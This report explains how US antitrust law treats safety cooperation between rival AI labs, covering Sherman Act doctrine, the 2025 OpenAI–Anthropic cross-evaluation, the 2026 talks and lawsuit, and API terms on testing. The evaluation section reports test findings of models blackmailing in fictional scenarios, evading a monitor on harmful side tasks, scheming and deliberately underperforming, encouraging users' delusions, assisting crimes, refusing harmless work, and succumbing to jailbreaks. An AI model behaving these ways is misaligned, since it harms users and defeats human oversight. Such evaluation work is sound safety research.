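# Joint Safety Research by Competing AI Labs under US Antitrust Law

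## How US antitrust law judges cooperation between rivals

In joint AI safety research, competing AI developers work together to find, measure or reduce harmful behaviour by AI models or misuse of them. Most of these developers are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. These labs compete for the same customers and researchers. They also test each other's models occasionally, exchange safety findings and jointly fund research, in part through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that several of them use to cooperate on safety and security.

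In the United States, antitrust law (elsewhere usually called competition law) limits such projects. Rivals may do a good deal of research together, but they may not make agreements that restrain competition. No court has yet applied the law to safety research, so its legal status has to be inferred. The Congressional Research Service's *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that neither the Justice Department nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal enforcers, had by then sued any company for anticompetitive conduct related to generative AI. The fullest treatment of the question so far is Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge, but that the uncertainty still deters labs. Anthropic has asked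 regulators to say what they would permit.

### What counts as an agreement

The most important rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade" among the states or with foreign nations. A plaintiff has to prove that separate firms agreed on something and that their agreement unreasonably restrains trade. Courts added the word "unreasonably", which is not in the text, because every contract binds someone and so restrains trade a little. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that Section 1, read literally, would outlaw all of private contract law.

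An agreement does not have to be signed. A Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes refers to an "understanding or meeting of the minds" between competitors. Section 1 does not cover parallel conduct that each firm chooses independently. For example, two labs might read the same alarming paper and each hold back a model for a month without communicating. Each may even guess that the other will do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court declined to treat that kind of mutual awareness as a violation. If the labs instead promised each other that they would delay, that would be an agreement.

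OpenAI's charter shows how hard it can be to separate unilateral conduct from an agreement between rivals. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans across intellectual tasks) before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that a commitment only to stop competing would probably be unilateral. Assistance is more likely to involve an agreement, because the other project presumably has to accept it and the charter provides for "case-by-case agreements". It is unclear whether the clause would ever take effect, since the charter gives no firm criteria for when it applies.

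### Three ways of judging an agreement

Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the outcome depends heavily on which standard the court applies to it.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns a type of agreement without examining its actual effect on the market. Price fixing is the standard case. Agreements between competitors to divide up markets or restrict output usually get the same treatment, and good intentions are not a defense. Felstead gives examples of such agreements that well-meaning labs could make. Two labs might promise not to undercut each other's prices so that both can keep paying for safety research. Or one might take business customers and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating effort. A court would probably condemn both agreements without giving much consideration to arguments about safety.

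Courts do not always apply the per se rule. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) concerned limits on televised football set by the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs US college sport. The Supreme Court declined to condemn the limits automatically, because a sports league cannot offer a product unless its members agree on some rules.

Quick-look review lies between automatic condemnation and a full inquiry. Under *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a court can use it where someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could conclude that an arrangement would harm customers and markets. The court then asks the defendants for a justification without first requiring a long study of the market. Feng (2022) points out that the Supreme Court has since suggested using the quick look to uphold restraints as well as to strike them down. This gives defendants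 a new argument, but Feng thinks it also risks adding to the already considerable confusion in the lower courts. Two labs that swap test results on public models might well make this argument, but they could not be sure a court would accept it.

Everything else falls under the rule of reason, a case-by-case inquiry into whether an agreement harms competition on balance. The U.S. Supreme Court described this as the presumptive test in *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021), and courts decide most US antitrust cases under it. The burden of proof moves back and forth between plaintiff and defendant.

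The plaintiff must first prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), a dispute over contract terms that kept merchants from steering customers towards other cards, the plaintiffs lost in the U.S. Supreme Court because they had not proved this. A plaintiff who challenged a safety project would have to define a market, show that the labs have power in it, and show that the project made models more expensive or worse, delayed their release, or reduced their number. Market power would be easier to argue because few companies can train frontier models, but harm would be harder to show if every lab went on selling as before.

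If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint, such as a better product or wider choice. Courts examine that reason closely. In *Alston*, for example, college athletes challenged the NCAA's caps on what schools could give them, and the NCAA barely disputed the harm. It argued that the caps preserved amateurism and so gave viewers something distinct from professional sport. The trial court, whose findings the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed, thought the evidence thin. The NCAA's only economist on consumer demand had not studied any standard measure of demand, and had instead interviewed people the defence lawyers chose. The court accepted only that a bar on unlimited payments unrelated to education might help keep viewers interested.

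The burden then returns to the plaintiff, who can still win by showing that a less restrictive alternative would achieve the same benefit. In *Alston*, the plaintiffs won this way on education-related benefits such as tutoring and paid internships, because the NCAA could allow them and still keep college sport distinct. The Supreme Court affirmed unanimously because, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, significantly less restrictive rules would serve the same purpose. But Alston & Bird (2021), a law firm's advisory on the case, quotes the Court's remark that businesses need not use "anything like the least restrictive means". The same passage warns judges against treating the steps as a "rote checklist".

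If the benefit is real and nobody can identify a less restrictive way to achieve it, a court has to balance the benefit against the harm. The three-step framework does not list balancing as a separate step, but *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the whole rule of reason as balancing. The comparison would be awkward for safety research because judges have far less experience weighing a later release against a smaller chance of catastrophe than weighing a higher price against a better product.

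### Why "competition is unsafe" is no defence

Frontier labs often say that racing each other leaves too little time for precautions. That may be true, but it fails as a defence under Section 1 for a reason that goes back to a dispute about engineers' fees.

Under the rule of reason, a court asks how an agreement affects competition and leaves to Congress the question of whether competition is good for the industry. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to a safety argument in *Professional Engineers*. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that barred members from submitting competitive bids, so a client had to choose an engineer on reputation before discussing the fee. When the government sued in 1972, the Society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, inferior work and so endanger the public. The trial court made no finding on whether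 this was true, and the Supreme Court held that none was needed because the argument was "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The Court refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, foods and aircraft components can all cause serious harm if their makers get them wrong, so an exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The Court also said the Act rests on the premise that competition improves safety as well as price and quality, even if there are exceptions. Five of the eight justices who took part joined the reasoning in full. Justice Blackmun, with Justice Rehnquist, would have left more room for professions' ethical rules, but agreed that this ban was unlawful. In *Alston*, more than forty years later, the Court again refused to exempt restraints because they serve "uniquely important social objectives", as Faegre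 Drinker notes. Nothing in the two decisions suggests that a court would grant an exception if a lab argued that catastrophic AI risk differs in kind from the risk of a bridge collapsing.

Rivals can still argue that cooperation produces a better product. The engineers' argument suggests a way to distinguish that claim from their own. Their ban was meant to protect the public by keeping fees up, and the U.S. Supreme Court observed that it would not have served its purpose if it had left fees alone. A safety project can likewise be judged by whether its benefit depends on the labs competing less. If Anthropic's testers find a flaw in an OpenAI model that OpenAI's own testers missed, the model improves while both companies compete as hard as before. A pact to slow down is different because its benefit comes from the slowdown itself.

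*Professional Engineers* also permits some conduct that favors safety. A firm may decide on its own to compete less aggressively, and a customer may choose to pay more for a safer product. Neither decision can be challenged under antitrust law. In a footnote, the Court adds that judges have upheld safety-related limits on how a product is marketed, provided that the limits have no anticompetitive effect and are reasonably ancillary to the seller's aim of protecting the public or itself. "Ancillary" means subordinate to a legitimate purpose and reasonably necessary to it. Because the footnote concerns a seller's limits on the marketing of its product, it gives only modest support to an agreement between rivals.

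### Who can sue, and for what

Labs can face antitrust cases from four sources. The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law. Businesses and individuals can also sue for damages, and the FTC says they bring most antitrust suits. Reassurance from the federal agencies would not bind a customer or rival with a claim, as Felstead cautions, and the next administration may take a different view.

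A violation of Section 1 is a felony. The statutory text in FindLaw's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* sets maximum penalties of a $100 million fine for a corporation and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. The Justice Department's manual describes criminal cases in terms of price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation, so researchers who compare test results have little reason to fear prosecution. In civil cases the government mostly seeks an injunction, which can prohibit more than the original offence. The injunction against the engineers' society ended its bidding rule and also barred it from publishing any official opinion that competitive bidding is unethical. A similar order could bar a safety body from issuing certain recommendations to its members.

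Private plaintiffs normally recover treble damages, which are three times their proven loss. Liability is also joint and several, which means a plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one participant. If an agreement among four labs cost customers $100 million, the award is $300 million, and the lab with the smallest part in the project may have to pay all of it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets some joint ventures limit their liability to the actual loss.

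### A ladder of safety cooperation

The legal risk of safety cooperation generally rises as the labs learn more about each other's business and as they give up more freedom to make their own decisions. No court has ruled on any of the arrangements below, so this report ranks them by risk using the general antitrust rules.

**Publishing research** carries almost no antitrust risk, because the lab acts alone and rivals read the paper like anyone else. That could change if several labs promise each other to keep a class of results secret, since the promise is itself a restraint that someone can challenge. It could also change if a safety report announces future prices or offers to delay a product if rivals do the same, which starts to look like an invitation to collude.

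**Testing a rival's released model** adds contact between the companies but reveals little private information, since the tester uses a product available to any customer. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own evaluations on the other's public models. Any dealings beyond ordinary customer access deserve closer attention, such as special permissions or conversations between staff about future plans. Felstead suggests that the two companies may have used only public models because they feared scrutiny.

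**Testing an unreleased model** could catch a dangerous flaw before it reaches the public, but it also shows the tester what a rival is about to sell and perhaps when. Felstead notes that access to the model may let a competitor infer market-sensitive facts even if nobody mentions a launch date. The risk is modest if a small team sees the model and reports only on safety, but far greater if the results reach the people who plan the tester's own releases and prices.

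**Sharing safety methods** covers evaluation techniques, training methods that make models behave better, and reports of incidents and near misses. Felstead counts incident reports among the exchanges least likely to cause serious trouble. Sharing technical content is mostly harmless to competition. The main risk is sharing competitively sensitive information, which means non-public facts about prices, costs, customers, product plans or release dates that help rivals coordinate. The risk also depends on whether each lab stays free to ignore what it receives. If an exchange requires the labs to adopt the same safeguards and no others, they can no longer compete on safeguards.

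**Pooling staff and compute** (the computing power used in AI research) goes beyond exchanging information and creates a research joint venture, in which separate firms carry out research together. This can lower or raise legal risk. Real integration makes the rule of reason the likely standard and gives the labs a much stronger procompetitive argument, since together they can run tests that none could afford alone. But a venture can also bring assets and decisions that the labs used to control separately under joint control. A court would want to know how much of the field's safety research the members account for, whether each may still do its own, and what shared staff learn and bring back to their own labs.

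**Agreeing on releases** could trigger the per se rule, because a pact among labs to delay models or limit their capabilities closely resembles an output restriction. Felstead nonetheless thinks a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, which is why this case has drawn more attention than the rest. He analyzes a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop similar work until they have adequate precautions in place.

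The legal risk of such a pause depends mainly on how the labs commit to it. If each lab pauses independently, under public pressure but without a promise, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a contract to pause, Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would hold the pause per se illegal. Separate contracts with a common auditor do not remove the problem, because one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the labs an arguable case for being judged under the rule of reason. Only a pause required by law or regulation is clearly legal under antitrust law.

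## The 2025 OpenAI–Anthropic evaluations

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models, and on 27 August each company published its results. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major cross-lab exercise in safety testing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) gives Anthropic's account. Together, the two reports describe an agreement between direct competitors in enough detail to apply Section 1 to it.

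### How the exercise worked

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are general-purpose models that answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini write out hidden reasoning before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

Each company tested the other's models through the other's public API, the interface that software developers pay to use, so neither had to hand over a copy of a model. The only exception to ordinary access was that each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models that would otherwise have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves rather than ChatGPT or the Claude app, which add further instructions and filters and may behave differently.

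Each company also withheld some information. Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models, so it could not run tests that depend on that text. OpenAI saw reasoning text from the Claude models and published extracts. The exercise did not include GPT-5 because OpenAI launched it in early August, after the testing had ended. Bowman and colleagues explain that the companies showed each other their results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. Neither company describes any exchange of prices, customer information or launch plans.

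### What the tests found

If anyone challenged the exercise, the companies would have to point to these findings as its benefit.

Anthropic's broadest test covered misuse. An AI agent built on Claude played users with harmful aims in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones, and a second Claude model scored them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly dangerous or criminal requests, and in most cases the simulated user only had to ask. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same failings but resisted more. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. Anthropic then ran a different auditing agent 50 times on each model, and o3 did no better than the Claude models, so its lead in the first test depended partly on how that test was designed.

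Caution makes a model less useful if it leads the model to refuse harmless work. In the same extreme scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%.

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users or flattering them too readily, was a problem for every model except o3. In the most worrying cases, a model urged a simulated user with apparent delusions to seek help, then encouraged the delusions once the user ignored the advice. This happened most with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's own leading models.

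Anthropic also put the models into fictional situations in which they could choose to do harm, for example by blackmailing someone. o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their figures cannot be compared with those for the others. Another test asked models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, and the Claude models succeeded more often. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns and so made them less capable.

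In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, which were run without web browsing, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also hallucinated more. In a second test, which used short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. The Claude models seem to have guessed less often than o3 and to have had about as much factual knowledge.

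The Claude models did best on instruction hierarchy tests, which measure whose instructions a model follows when the developer's and the user's conflict. They and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 at keeping a password secret, and the Claude models scored slightly higher than o3 when users tried to talk them out of the developer's rules. The Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. But when OpenAI's staff read the failures on one of the jailbreak tests, they traced most of the gap to mistakes by the automatic grader.

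The scheming tests looked for models that lie, cheat or deliberately underperform. OpenAI had built 13 simulated tasks with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and ran each one 100 times per model. In one task, an agent must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that the tool would produce a much better outcome. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on schemed more. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the average scheming rate stayed below 25% for every model. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two developers' models.

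Both companies warn against using these results to rank the models. OpenAI designed almost all of the scheming tasks to catch its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic built its tool-use software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all conversations. Some models' reasoning also included statements that they were probably in a test, which may have changed how they behaved. Every scenario was artificial, so the percentages cannot predict how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

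It is harder to tell how much the companies learned about their own products. OpenAI reports that Anthropic's criticisms generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on, and that its own tests had already shown o3 to be robust. It found Anthropic's unusual scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, more novel. Bowman and colleagues say that OpenAI showed them limitations in Claude and that the work on OpenAI's models improved their own tests. The benefit is real but moderate, and the evidence for it comes mostly from the companies themselves.

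### The exercise under Section 1

A plaintiff could easily prove an agreement, because Bowman and colleagues write in their first sentence that the companies "agreed to evaluate each other's public models". The understanding evidently also covered the relaxed filters, the advance look at results and publication on the same day.

It is much harder to find anything the agreement restrained. Each company remained free to set its prices, sign up customers and launch products, and both updated their models before the reports came out. Two terms could have done some harm in another setting. Waiting to publish together kept the results from customers for some weeks, and seeing a rival's criticism in advance gave each company a chance to bargain over the wording. There is little sign of such bargaining. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models would assist with serious crimes, and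 OpenAI reported that Claude would not answer most of the questions on some factual tests.

Under the rule of reason, the case would therefore probably fail at the first step, for lack of harm to customers. If a court did consider benefits, the companies could name several. The tests gave each developer evidence of weaknesses to fix and gave the testers a chance to improve their methods. Customers received a comparison of competing products that the seller had not written, and Anthropic released some of its test materials for others to use. None of these benefits requires the companies to compete less. Publishing a rival's weaknesses may even push both to compete harder on safety, whereas the engineers' society wanted its ban on bidding to reduce competition.

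In the unlikely event that a plaintiff reached the third step, on less restrictive alternatives, it could quote Anthropic's own staff. Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of their safety testing because they take so much organising, and they describe openly releasing test materials as more scalable. The companies could answer that publishing materials does not provide relaxed filters or a rival's researchers to run the tests. But the argument would matter only if the exercise had harmed competition.

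### How small changes would alter the case

If OpenAI had let Anthropic test GPT-5 in June 2025, the safety benefit would probably have been larger, because OpenAI could have fixed problems before launch. In fact, OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the public read about flaws in its older models. But earlier testing would also have given Anthropic an advance look at its main rival's next product. The rule of reason would still have applied, but the companies would also have needed to show that the testers had told Anthropic's commercial staff nothing about GPT-5.

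If the companies had tested only public models but kept the results private, both could still have improved their products, but customers would have lost the comparison, which is one of the best arguments for the exercise. A promise not to publish would also have prevented either company from advertising that its model had done better. The companies could easily defend removing dangerous details from published conversations, as Anthropic did, or briefly delaying publication while a developer fixes a flaw, but a promise never to publish would be harder to justify.

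A shared pass mark would raise a different problem if the companies promised each other not to sell any model below it, because they would be agreeing on what kinds of product may reach the market. If they only published a score they considered acceptable, buyers could ignore it. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical commentary by AI Central, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can clear it. The 2025 results show how that could happen without bad intent. OpenAI's models would have lost points under a pass mark for tool use because Anthropic had built the software for Claude, and Claude would have lost points under one for jailbreaks because of a faulty grader. A small developer that had no part in designing the tests would be at a greater disadvantage than either company.

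Finally, if each company had promised to hold back any model that failed the other's tests, the agreement would have carried the legal risk of a coordinated pause, even if the tests themselves were exactly the same. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of unnamed antitrust experts, most respondents opposed a special exemption for coordinated slowdowns but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent, citing *Professional Engineers*, doubted that a court could let gains in safety offset lost competition at all.

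### Why the labs tested only public models

Felstead says that fear of scrutiny is "potentially" the reason the exercise left out unreleased models, but he offers no direct evidence. Anthropic's request for antitrust guidance in 2024 is indirect evidence, since it shows that the company was already concerned about the subject. This makes his explanation plausible, but it does not show that antitrust concerns kept unreleased models out in 2025.

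Commercial secrecy would explain the same choice. Close testing reveals what a model can do and where it fails, which a company hides before a launch. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, adds two further worries. The first is distillation, in which a competitor uses a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The second is liability, because if a rival warns a company in writing about a flaw and the company launches anyway, injured customers can use the warning against it. Ehsan writes for an investment site and is reasoning about incentives, without inside knowledge of the talks, but the liability point applies especially to models not yet on sale.

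OpenAI has let non-competitors test its unreleased models. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the American and British AI safety institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its public release in December 2024. This fits every explanation equally well, since a government institute is not a competitor that might steal secrets or whose agreement with OpenAI would raise Section 1 concerns.

Practical obstacles also affected which models were tested. Anthropic left out o3-pro, a public model, because Anthropic's software did not work well with the API that o3-pro required. Antitrust may have been one of several reasons for the choice of models, but there is no evidence that it was the main one.

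### The talks of 2026

Wider cooperation became an urgent question in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to restrain development of the most advanced systems. He thought some of the necessary safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one.

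On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He said that the three needed no waiver and compared their work to safety cooperation among airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable, summarising a Bloomberg report, said the discussions appeared to concern safety and not an agreement to slow or halt development. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the companies were also working on an industry standards body.

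Lehane is probably right if the companies mean to repeat something like the 2025 exercise. His statement is less convincing for a standards body, where the risk depends on whether members must follow the standards and whom the standards exclude. His view also does not bind anyone else. On the same day, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, and that the companies seemed to want barriers against new competitors. He was criticising exemptions and did not say that the existing talks were illegal.

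Private plaintiffs moved faster than the agencies. On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action in federal court in California, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products, and they want treble damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, says the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They also cite the discussion of a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Lehane's disclosure as confirmation that they went ahead.

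The case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Executives can publicly endorse the same idea without promising one another anything, and *Twombly* requires more than parallel conduct. Lehane confirmed that the companies were talking about safety, but not that they had agreed to slow down. The case still shows why a lab's lawyers might hesitate over an innocuous testing project, because plaintiffs can use meetings between rivals as evidence of an agreement on something else.

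OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile come close to a second round of testing. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes a legally binding contract under which each company would test the other's commercially available models through an API and would not retain the data. The proposed deal left out unreleased models, even though OpenAI was saying publicly that safety work needed no waiver. The ban on keeping data suggests that the companies were worried about their secrets.

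Sources disagree about what happened to the deal. In September, Mint described the negotiations as ongoing, and Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that details might change as talks continued. Both relied on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, whose headline is in the past tense. Ehsan, citing a podcast's summary of the coverage, says that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The headline fits his account better, but he gives no evidence that antitrust was the cause.

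As of mid-November 2026, no completed successor to the 2025 exercise appears to be public. That month, Kumari found in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models.

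## Access to a rival's model for safety testing

Any paying customer can query a frontier model through its API, but thorough safety testing goes beyond what developers let ordinary customers do. Testers ask for dangerous instructions, try to talk the model out of its safeguards and send thousands of automated prompts, which can look like an attack to the developer. The developer's filters may also stop a test before the model answers, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of theirs for each other in 2025. Customers may also have no way to buy access to some of the best evidence, such as a model's private reasoning.

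A rival faces more suspicion than other testers because it builds competing models. The prompts that reveal a model's weaknesses can also reveal its strengths, and the rival could train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

### What the published terms allow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid business customers to use their models to build competing ones. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are dated 17 June 2025 and still had that date when ConductAtlas, a service that archives such documents, checked them on 21 October 2026. ConductAtlas also reports that the current OpenAI Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. The OpenAI wording below comes from the May 2025 edition, and OpenAI's current consumer terms contain very similar bans. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 23 March 2026.

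| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 edition) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing models | No access "to build a competing product or service" | No use of outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete" | No use "to develop models that compete with the Services" |
| Reverse engineering | Customers may not "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" | Customers may not "Reverse Engineer any aspect of the Services" | Customers may not "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component" |
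| Getting around safeguards | No specific clause, but a separate Usage Policy applies | Customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Customers may not attempt to "bypass these protective measures" |
| Benchmarking and safety testing | No specific clause | Not mentioned among the restrictions | No specific clause |

If a lab's terms don't mention benchmarking, a rival can run ordinary comparisons on its model, but it can't do everything a safety test requires. OpenAI's and Google's terms on safeguards appear to forbid jailbreak tests without permission. The ban on using outputs to develop competing models is harder to apply. Suppose Anthropic's staff find a jailbreak that works on an OpenAI model, then use the transcripts to train Claude to resist it. This makes Claude safer, but it also uses OpenAI's outputs to develop a competing model.

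A tester who misjudges what the rules allow can lose access in the middle of a study. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, and may end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Under its May 2025 terms, OpenAI could also suspend customers for violations, and customers who broke the restrictions lost the usual protection against claims for lost profits. Those terms also required written permission before either party used the other's name on its website or in its media. The clause was probably aimed at marketing, but a lab that planned to publish a critical report would want to settle first whether the clause applied to it.

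### The dispute of August 2025

Uncertainty about what counts as testing caused a public dispute while OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing their joint results. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic objected to OpenAI engineers using its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

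OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was normal practice. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI said it respected the decision but found it disappointing. Anthropic also said it would give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

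The companies therefore agreed in principle that rivals may test each other's models. They disagreed about whether OpenAI had done more than that, and the public statements do not settle the question. Comparing two models on coding tasks is benchmarking, but if engineers use the scores to decide what to fix before a launch, the comparison also helps them build a competing product. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) already contained the ban on building competing products before the dispute. Crouse notes that Anthropic had also cut off Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, earlier in 2025 after rumours that OpenAI might buy it.

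### When a lab refuses access on its own

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so it does not apply when a lab decides by itself to deny a rival access to its model. The rival would have to rely on Section 2, which forbids monopolizing a market or attempting to. It would need to show that the lab had monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it, and that the refusal was an improper way to get or keep that power.

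Such claims rarely succeed. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a law firm that was an AT&T customer complained that Verizon, the dominant local telephone carrier, was giving rival carriers poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that even a monopolist generally has no antitrust duty to help its competitors. The Court's reasons apply well beyond telephones. It said that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest in valuable facilities and requires judges to set the terms of trade. Forced sharing also makes competitors negotiate with each other, which may help them collude.

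The main exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four mountains at a Colorado resort and for years had sold a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Aspen Skiing because the evidence suggested it was willing to give up sales and annoy its customers to damage its rival. In *Trinko*, the Court described that case as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

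In August 2025, OpenAI could have pointed to some similarities with *Aspen Skiing*, because Anthropic had stopped selling it access to Claude while continuing to sell the same service to other customers. But several companies sold frontier models, so monopoly power would have been hard to prove. Anthropic also had an ordinary business reason to stop, since it wanted to keep a competitor from using Claude to build its own product, and it offered to continue access for evaluation. The result might be different if one lab came to dominate the market and withdrew paid access from a rival whose tests had embarrassed it. Even then, the rival would have to show harm to competition, not just the loss of a chance to do safety research.

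### When a contract limits the tester

A lab that grants a competitor access on conditions has made an agreement that a plaintiff can challenge under Section 1. A court would most likely apply the rule of reason, because the conditions help make the access possible. Few labs would show a competitor anything unusual if the competitor could train on it.

Restrictions on comparison are harder to justify. An undated customer agreement from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bars the use of tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. Developers have an interest in stopping break-ins, but a ban on benchmarking also keeps buyers from learning how the product compares with others. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* let customers evaluate and test preview models but forbid them to disclose outputs to third parties without written permission. This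 restriction is easier to defend because the products are unfinished, and Google exempts listed models used through its enterprise platform. Google's Gemini terms also forbid customers to "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" answers that draw on its search engine. Read literally, this clause would prevent a rival from studying how Gemini handles false or dangerous information it finds online.

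A company that restricts the use of its own product will rarely harm competition enough to lose a rule-of-reason case, especially if outside evaluators can still publish comparisons. An agreement between two leading labs not to publish such comparisons would be much riskier.

If several labs agree on whom to admit or refuse, the agreement can violate Section 1 even though each lab could have refused alone. A shared list of banned testers would therefore need a better justification than the same decisions made separately. The legal risk is greatest when the labs control something an excluded developer needs to compete.

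### Drafting a model access agreement

A lab can avoid much of this uncertainty with a written agreement that replaces the standard terms for a particular test. For example, a developer could agree to let a rival test a released model with its filters relaxed and its private reasoning visible.

**Purpose.** The agreement should limit use of the model to finding, measuring or reducing harmful behaviour, and define what that includes. The 2025 dispute shows why it should also state whether testers may run the same tests on their own unreleased models. Testers should be free to fix a flaw in their own model after finding it in the rival's, since this is one of the main benefits of the exercise. Permitting testing only for a private report to the developer would protect few additional secrets but would prevent any public comparison.

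Limiting access to a short list of named testers, none of whom works on pricing, launches or training competing models, keeps private information away from people who could use it commercially. Anthropic already limits confidential information to people who need to know it, but a capabilities researcher at a frontier lab might meet that test, so a named list is stricter. A list is harder for a small lab, where the same few researchers may both test models and train them, so the agreement could let such a lab hire outside testers.

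The developer needs to log the tester's prompts and the model's answers to check that nobody is copying the model or misusing the relaxed filters. But the logs also show the tester's methods. If the developer trains on the prompts, its next model may pass the same tests without being any safer. The agreement should give the logs to a security team, forbid their use in training and set a date for deleting them.

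The standard terms give testers part of this protection. Anthropic may not train on what business customers submit, and Google uses paid customers' logs only to enforce its rules and meet legal requirements. On its unpaid service, however, Google may in most countries use prompts to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. A rival that ran secret tests there could reveal them to Google.

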